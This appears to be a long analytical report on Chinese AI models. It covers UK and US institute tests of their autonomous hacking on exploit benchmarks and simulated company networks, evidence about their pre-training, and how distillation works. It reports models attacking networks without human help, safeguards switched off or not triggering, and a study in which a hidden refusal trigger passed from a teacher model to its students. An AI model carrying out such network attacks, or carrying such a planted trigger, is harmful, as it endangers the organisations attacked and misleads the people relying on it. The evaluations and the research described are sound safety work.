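Anthropic describes ExploitBench's standard score as the average number of capabilities, out of 16, that a model reaches. The percentages above are not rates of successful attack. If the two institutes used the same average, K3 reached about five capabilities per flaw and the American models about twelve. Most of K3's points would then have come from the early stages.

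The difference is larger at the top level, arbitrary code execution. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's true success rate was probably below 7%, since a model with a 7% rate would score zero out of 41 only about one time in twenty.

K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

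In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. K3's single success three months later is not clearly worse than either result, but American companies' models had improved by then. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026), and by the time of the K3 assessment the best result was 7 of 10.

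The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. They left K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities. The gap in what ordinary customers could get from them would have been smaller. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and K3's position on CAISI's overall scale of hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

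The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposed that distillation could explain K3's weak result. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers might learn programming from them without learning to write exploits. K3's result is poor evidence for this, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had also failed in May to achieve code execution on any flaw, and their failure can be explained without distillation.

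### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests of Moonshot's next model on three new ranges. AISI used Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June 2026, to represent the best closed models of that month. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the results and conditions.

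| Range | Defences | Planted route? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Basic hardening, with antivirus software on every machine | Yes | 3 complete attacks in 10; average step 20 of 23 | 2 complete attacks in 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts; the model starts outside the network | Yes | 1 complete attack in 10 | None; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
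| Zero Energy | Stronger controls; a security review found no known way in | No | None in 12 | None in 12 |

Both models ran in the same agent software, without internet access and with up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI again switched off the American model's safeguards and used the Chinese one as Moonshot sells it. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. As in the earlier ranges, there were no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms.

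Ten attempts are too few to rank two models that perform so similarly. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate of 3% to 56%. If one model's true success rate is 50% and another's is 25%, and each makes ten attempts, the weaker model will do at least as well as the stronger about one time in six.

The average steps were almost equal, and they are more informative because they include failed attempts. However, Doing Life Advanced is a harder version of the same network, so its result is not fully independent of the first. Both models failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so that test doesn't show which is better. Given these results, a large difference between the models at this kind of task is unlikely, but one could still be moderately better.

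AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported a week earlier that two OpenAI models broke into that network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12 at a median of $168. K3.1 Pro succeeded in 0 of 12, and even with samples this small, chance could not plausibly produce that difference. A setup error may have inflated it, because the OpenAI models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login credentials, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

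K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". Whether it would hold had been an open question in July, and K3.1 Pro had now reached the level of an American model released after the April advances. The figure of four and a half months is rough, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with only one older model. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. If the same is true on these ranges, K3.1 Pro matched what American companies had achieved by April, and its lag was about six months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If K3.1 Pro is as good as that model, the lag was about three months.

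### Why the July and December results differ

Most of the apparent progress between July and December comes from a change in which American models were used for comparison. In July the two institutes compared K3 with the best American models at the time, whereas in December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with a model that was already several months old.

If AISI had used the December method in July, it would have compared K3 with American models from about February, and K3 would probably have looked level with them. GLM-5.2 had already matched Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, on the short exercises, and K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests they shared. By the July method, K3.1 Pro was far behind in December, because it never completed a range that GPT-6 Astra completed every time. Each method gives much the same result in July and December, so the two announcements together do not show that China has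 caught up.

The tests also differed. K3 did worst at writing exploits, which AISI did not test in December, so K3.1 Pro's success on the ranges does not show how much of the gap on ExploitBench remains. Breaking into an ordinary company network may depend more on patience and combining known weaknesses than on defeating a modern browser's protections.

Moonshot had also given K3.1 Pro additional post-training on hundreds of kinds of task, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That probably helped with long attacks, in which a model has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes, but the model's hacking ability still trailed its programming ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a practical programming test, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that solved Zero Energy when K3.1 Pro could not. A lead in general programming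 is therefore a poor guide to which model leads in hacking.

### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

K3.1 Pro achieved these results even though Moonshot had tried to limit its hacking ability. According to Maier, the company saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the part of post-training where the model learns by trial and reward. Before releasing the weights, it removed that material and those tasks but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

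Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser). The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and gets three attempts at arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

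The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved four tasks in five. Deleting the explicit security material may have had a limited effect because writing exploits draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The size of the effect may also be uncertain. The two rates match two and four failures out of 21 tasks, so the whole difference might be two tasks, although the rates would also fit some larger tests.

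Outsiders cannot check Moonshot's test or compare its difficulty with ExploitBench's. The 81% does not contradict K3's zero on V8, because the model and the targets differed. Moonshot's test also covers only exploit writing, so it does not measure how the removal affected K3.1 Pro's performance on whole networks.

Moonshot said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's results are consistent with that claim but do not test the part about exploit writing. It is also unclear how long the reduction in the model's exploit-writing ability will last once the weights are public, because others can train it further on security tasks. Moonshot has already trained a version that writes exploits better than the one it published, so tests of the public model probably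 understate what the company can build.

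## Evidence that Chinese companies train their own models

DeepSeek and Moonshot almost certainly pre-trained their own base models. Both have published weights in sizes and designs that nobody had released before, along with long technical accounts of the training, and outsiders can check much of this. The companies have disclosed far less about the sources of their training data, so the evidence does not rule out that they trained on some answers from American models.

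### What outsiders can check

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, read the file that describes its design and test whether it performs as claimed. These checks rule out the possibility that a company has simply renamed another developer's model, because weights work only in a network of the shape they came from. A developer can enlarge or trim an existing network, but only with access to its weights, and the weights of the leading American models are secret.

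Some designs can also be traced to a company's earlier models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention. *Attention* is the part of a model that relates each new token to earlier text. Ordinary attention compares the new token with every earlier one, which takes much more computation in long documents, whereas Moonshot's method keeps a running summary of fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) includes an outside analysis of K3's published configuration, in which 69 of the model's 93 layers use the summary and 24 can draw on the whole text. In Kimi Linear, an earlier and much smaller Moonshot model, 7 of 27 layers could draw on the whole text. The share is 26% in both models, although K3 has 58 times as many parameters.

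One would expect this of a company that tested a design at small scale and then used it in a larger model. Moonshot could not have obtained the design by querying Claude, because a model's answers reveal almost nothing about how its layers are arranged.

Developers outside China have adopted Chinese methods. DeepSeek used multi-head latent attention in its V2 and V3 models to save scarce chip memory. A model stores numbers about every earlier token while it writes. With V3's settings, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while DeepSeek's method stores 576, about 57 times fewer. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, built with government funding, that uses the same method.

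### A consistency check on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough figures for outsiders to test whether the training run was physically possible.

V3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and send each token to only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. An active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the prediction. The computation for pre-training is therefore roughly

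6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. To finish in that time, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's peak of about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large training run. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the peak is twice as high. The chips reached only a sixth of that higher peak, which is not suspiciously fast either.

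DeepSeek said that it finished pre-training in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. This is consistent with the chip-hours, which come to 54 days when divided by the number of chips.

The reported run is therefore plausible, but the calculation does not prove that it happened as described. Outsiders can verify the number of active parameters from the weights, but DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens and chip-hours. The computation would take about 460,000 chip-hours even at the chips' peak 8-bit speed, so the calculation can rule out only claims below that figure. It could not show that a company had used five million chip-hours and reported half as many.

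The calculation also cannot show where the data came from, because training on a token takes the same compute whether a person or a model wrote it. But American models are very unlikely to have written most of V3's pre-training data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, buying all 14.8 trillion tokens would cost $148 million. Even the September advisory accuses Z.ai of extracting only "billions of tokens", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

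Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, so DeepSeek could have used a large collection of answers from American models at that stage without visibly changing the total. Chip-hours are therefore nearly useless as evidence about post-training, where distillation matters most. They are good evidence about pre-training, but distillation matters least at that stage.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

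DeepSeek's best-known figure, $5.576 million, is V3's training cost at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. It covers pre-training, post-training and the 119,000 GPU hours DeepSeek used to teach the model to handle longer texts.

That figure is the cost of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying a cluster. It is a reasonable estimate of what the final run cost, but many people took it for the cost of creating DeepSeek's technology. It is misleading to compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading American system costs, because the American figure includes much of what DeepSeek's leaves out.

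In September 2026, the American agencies said that the $5.6 million also excluded the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation, The Next Web reports. If DeepSeek did use such data, it may have paid little for it, since a billion tokens at $10 per million cost $10,000. It would have saved more by not having to fund the research and human labour that American companies had put into making their models' answers worth copying. A calculation of chip rental would exclude that research and labour no matter who trained the model.

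### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek could have matched OpenAI's reasoning models without copying their reasoning. The company reports an experiment in which it gave V3's base model questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers but did not show it any worked solutions.

The model attempted each question 16 times. The training software then compared every attempt's reward with the others in its group:

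advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for layout, which this example ignores.) The software adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 rounds, the model learned from about 5.3 million attempts of its own. Its success rate on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, and its answers grew longer.

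The experimental model, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning, tidied up with help from human annotators and DeepSeek-V3. It later added about 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1. This was distillation, but by DeepSeek's account the teachers were its own models. A further 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. Some of these came from V3's post-training data, so R1 inherited whatever sources DeepSeek had used for that data.

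### What DeepSeek told Nature's referees

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They also disclosed that training R1 on top of the base model cost the equivalent of $294,000.

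In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek concedes that its base model, V3, may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that V3's pre-training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It says that it did not intentionally include such answers in the final phase of pre-training.

This concession also matters for R1's reasoning. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. Learning by trial and reward therefore works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek says the reasoning in V3's pre-training data gave the model plausible solutions to build on. Some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models, and the same may be true for any developer that collected web pages after ChatGPT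 became popular.

The referees could examine the method but not the full training data, which DeepSeek has not published. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the company's denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that trial and reward alone could produce very high performance.

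Those replications are strong evidence that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning traces. They cannot show whether DeepSeek used them, because a developer with a working method might still add someone else's examples to save time.

DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than the accusation. It covers only OpenAI's reasoning examples and one model, R1, while the September advisory accuses the company of organised campaigns against several American models from late 2024 onwards. DeepSeek's statement to *Nature* could be true even if the company used Claude's answers to train R1 in other skills or to train later models.

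### The 2026 models

Chinese training runs have grown since V3. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the figures needed to apply the same formula to two later models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025). The last column shows the results.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
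| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2's base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, including images, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That roughly doubled the training computation. K3 is larger than any of these models, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 104 billion active parameters, so each training token requires more than twice as much computation as in V4-Pro.

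V4's main innovation is a form of attention that needs less computation and memory for very long texts. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries, so a text of a million tokens shrinks to about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek calculates that for a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored data that its predecessor V3.2 needed.

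DeepSeek also built on other people's published work. Outside researchers developed its training algorithm, Muon, and the "hyper-connections" that DeepSeek modified to keep the signal between layers stable. DeepSeek cites OpenAI for a method of limiting extreme values during training. Using published research is normal in both countries and requires no access to another company's model.

DeepSeek's account of the problems it had while training V4 is some of the best evidence that it did its own pre-training. The model's error rate sometimes jumped, and restarting from an earlier point did not stop the jumps from recurring. The engineers traced the problem to the model's expert sub-networks and the mechanism that assigns tokens to them. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's weights helped, but it slowed training by about 20% while in use, so the engineers switched it on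 only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why this works. A company that had only adapted another developer's base model would have had no reason to solve this problem.

In its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot credits K3's progress to several new methods. These include Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals, which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on, and a design that uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. By Moonshot's own estimate, these methods and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, so the same improvement took about 40% of the computation. The estimate does not separate the effect of the data from that of the methods.

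K3 also shows that independence can be a matter of degree. In *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on Moonshot's 47-page report, Diogenes explains that developers often build a model's image-processing component from SigLIP, a vision model that Google published. Moonshot tried SigLIP, found training less stable, and trained its own vision component from scratch instead.

### What the companies disclose about data

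DeepSeek says V4's pre-training data includes web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. It filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated text from the web, partly because models can deteriorate when trained on too much of it. This should have removed some American models' answers that had ended up on the web, though probably not the well-written ones. DeepSeek also added "agentic data" to improve V4's programming. Such data usually records a model using tools to complete a task, so its origin depends on which model was recorded.

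Moonshot had not disclosed its training datasets when K3 launched, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. This secrecy is weak evidence of distillation, since American companies do not publish their training data either.

In these reports, "distillation" means combining the skills of a company's own specialist models, so the word is not an admission of copying American ones. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then merged their skills into one model. At each step of the final model's answers, the specialists supplied the probability they would have given to every possible next token, from a vocabulary of about 128,000. American companies do not give customers probabilities for the full vocabulary, so DeepSeek could not have used Claude or GPT as a teacher in this way. According to Diogenes,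 Moonshot merged nine of its own specialists to make K3.

Answers from American models could have entered DeepSeek's training at an earlier stage. Before a specialist model began reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained it on what the company calls "high-quality, domain-specific data". That description would fit examples written by DeepSeek's staff, its older models or Claude.

### Chips as the limiting input

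American export controls make advanced chips hard for Chinese companies to get, but the final training run may not be the main difficulty. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million H800-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, the run would have taken about 70 days on the same cluster. Developers also need chips for experiments, post-training and serving customers.

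After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, the company designed the H800 for that market and could sell it there until Washington tightened the rules in 2023. Companies that bought H800s before then could legally keep using them. V3's 2,048 H800s are therefore not evidence of smuggling, although other Chinese firms have obtained smuggled chips.

A stockpile helps less as American companies buy newer chips. Scaling01 argues that measured capability gaps understate the American advantage, partly because a country with more and faster chips can run more copies of a model and serve them faster. The same post mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, which would make it more than three times the size of K3. Even if Chinese companies can match American designs, they may be unable to train or run models that large.

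Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek tested one of V4's methods, which lets chips exchange data and calculate at the same time, on both companies' hardware. It reported that the method was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version for ordinary use of a model, and up to 1.96 times as fast for some tasks that need quick replies. These tests show that DeepSeek was preparing to run V4 on Chinese chips, but they are not evidence that it pre-trained V4 on them. Pre-training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for weeks.

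On 16 November 2026 the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia, according to AsiaOne. New limits on sales cannot remove chips already in Chinese data centres, so they should affect future models more than current ones. They may also make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.

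Smuggled chips would make a Chinese model dependent on American technology but not a copy of an American model, because chips contain nothing that Claude or GPT has learned. If Moonshot had trained K3 on smuggled Nvidia chips with its own data, it would have broken export rules but still built an original model. If it had instead used Huawei chips and trained K3 on Claude's answers, part of the model's ability would have come from Anthropic even though the hardware was Chinese. Tighter chip controls would restrict training on smuggled chips much more than training on Claude's answers with Chinese hardware.

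## What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation can quickly teach a capable model to reason in a new way, but it does much less to fill gaps in what the model knows. In a 2025 experiment, training on a thousand worked answers from a Google model nearly doubled a Chinese model's score on a mathematics competition. In 2023, training weaker models on a much larger set of ChatGPT's answers made them sound like ChatGPT without making them more accurate.

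### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer the abilities of a large, slow network to a small one that needed less computation. They observed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain information. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities show which things the network treats as similar, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

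A network first gives each possible answer i a score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T).

T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and less than 0.01%, and a student would learn almost nothing from the last two. At T = 5 the probabilities are 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can learn that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

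The student then learns by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures its error:

loss = λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) × (−log q_c).

In the first term, p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature, and the term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the second, q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at the normal temperature. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to balance the two terms. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with little weight on the second. The factor T² compensates for the first term's weaker influence at high temperatures.

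On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Even with every 3 removed from its training images, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after one adjustment for its bias against the missing digit. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

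The same method works for language models, where the possible answers are the tokens in the vocabulary. Training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at every position in a text.

### Learning from text

Customers of Claude or ChatGPT do not receive the full probabilities, so an outsider trains the student to predict the teacher's words, just as in pre-training:

loss = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)).

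Here x is the question and y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. The loss is high when the student gives a low probability to what the teacher wrote. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls this method training on "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, but in the political dispute "distillation" usually means this method.

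Text gives the student less information per example than the teacher's probabilities do. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 70% of the time, "therefore" 20% and "hence" 10%. In the classic method the student is trained on all three numbers, while an outsider's student is trained on one sampled word. If the outsider could sample the next word thousands of times after the same text, the words would appear in the right proportions, and the average loss would be the same as in the classic method at T = 1. But long answers rarely repeat the same preceding text, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same probabilities.

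Some traits also transfer better than others when a student learns from the teacher's text without its probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher given a hidden trigger that made it refuse requests. The trigger passed weakly to students that learned from text and much more strongly to students that learned from probabilities. Training a teacher on a science benchmark, by contrast, improved every student's score on that benchmark, including the scores of students that learned from text.

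### Four uses of a rival's model

A developer can use a rival's model to supply sample answers or reasoning traces, grade attempts by the model being trained, or write practice tasks. These outputs are used at different stages of training. *Mid-training* continues pre-training on selected data. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the first part of post-training, teaches the model to predict example answers. *Reinforcement learning*, the method that produced R1-Zero, trains the model through trial and reward.

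| Use | What the teacher supplies | Stage | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers | Finished answers, programs or records of tool use | Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | The teacher's text |
| Reasoning traces | The working that leads to an answer | Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | The teacher's text |
| Grading | Marks for the student's attempts | Mainly reinforcement learning; also the selection of examples | Its own attempts |
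| Practice tasks | Problems, often with tests of the solution | Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts |

Reasoning traces usually teach a student model more than finished answers do, because the student can learn each step that leads to the answer. American companies hide or summarise their models' traces partly for this reason. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students learned less from summaries than from full traces but generally more than from answers alone, so summarising makes distillation less effective but does not prevent it.

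Grading by the teacher model is useful for work that software cannot check, such as an essay or a research plan. The developer can send the student model's attempts to the teacher with a marking guide, then use the marks as rewards to train the student. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that using Claude as a grader matters much. He considers the strongest models too expensive for grading and thinks DeepSeek used the small number of exchanges for an experiment or to begin training its own grader. The figures for DeepSeek support his view. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges of all kinds in the campaign, while R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Claude could hardly have graded a run of that size, though 150,000 grades might be enough to train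 another model to do so.

Practice tasks may be the most underrated of the four. According to Anthropic, a developer needs tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning, and Lambert says that finding good ones is often the hardest part of preparing training data. The teacher doesn't have to solve the tasks, because if it writes a problem and a reliable test, the student can find a solution on its own.

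Whether the teacher model grades the student's work or provides practice tasks, the student still has to make its own attempts. Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to repeat what it has done, so another model's attempts are a poor substitute. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, according to Lambert, and the developer has to supply that power itself.

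### The scale of the largest campaign

The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they contain

151 million × 2,000 ≈ 0.3 trillion tokens.

That is about 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of R1's post-training.

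The first comparison depends on the assumed number of tokens per exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 for similar campaigns, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses 10,000.

| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 2% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 trillion | 10% | 5% |
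| 25,000 | 3.8 trillion | 26% | 11% |

The higher totals probably overstate the amount of useful text. In agent work, each request usually repeats the conversation so far, so a token count includes the same passages many times. Developers also use many exchanges to clean or sort data they already have. This campaign concentrated on programming and agent tasks, whereas pre-training has to cover nearly everything people write about.

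The well-known public post-training datasets listed in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* grew from about 10 million tokens in 2023 to about 10 billion in 2025. Even the lowest estimate for the Alibaba campaign is 30 times the 2025 figure. A company with that much material could draw most of its post-training examples from Claude, but it would still need other data for nearly all of its pre-training.

More distilled data would not necessarily remove the need for ordinary pre-training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025) trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation from an existing teacher beat ordinary pre-training only up to an amount of computation that increased with the student's size. With enough data and computation, ordinary pre-training did at least as well. These students learned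 from the teacher's full output probabilities, so an outsider with only the teacher's text should expect a smaller advantage.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to match, and eventually the student stops benefiting. A weak teacher can still be useful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters made its student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6% better on unfamiliar text.

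### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), is the best-known evidence that distillation is overrated. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

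On objective tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters who did not know a subject missed the errors. Starting from a larger base model improved results, but training on more conversations barely helped.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type. A developer that wants a specific skill can therefore get it with far less data than general imitation would require.

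The negative result applies poorly to the Chinese companies of 2026. Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset was about 2,000 times smaller than the lowest estimate for the Alibaba campaign, and their largest base model had less than 1% as many parameters as Kimi K3. Their conversations also lacked the long reasoning traces that developers now seek. Gudibande and colleagues thought that imitation could replace expensive human-written examples for a developer that has a strong enough base model, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot now do.

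### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how little data a strong base model may need. They collected reasoning traces for about 59,000 questions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, then chose 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and cleanly presented. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

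The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when it was also made to think longer by inserting the word "Wait" at the point where it would have stopped. Its teacher solved 18. With only 30 problems, a difference of one could be luck.

The researchers' automatic grader marked the answer correct in only about 54% of the thousand traces. The student improved anyway, so it probably learned how to work through problems more than it memorised solutions. Qwen must already have contained most of the mathematical knowledge. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on a random thousand gave much worse results than training on the selected thousand.

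A weaker student model gains less from training on a stronger model's traces, especially on harder problems. *The Distillation Game* trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which is about a tenth the size of the Qwen model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% after training on answers alone. On the harder MATH benchmark, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on answers alone.

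### Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek carried out a much larger experiment with its own model as the teacher. It trained six Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's post-training, going through the whole set two or three times, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes. Epoch AI lists the scores of R1 and four of the Qwen students:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
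|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
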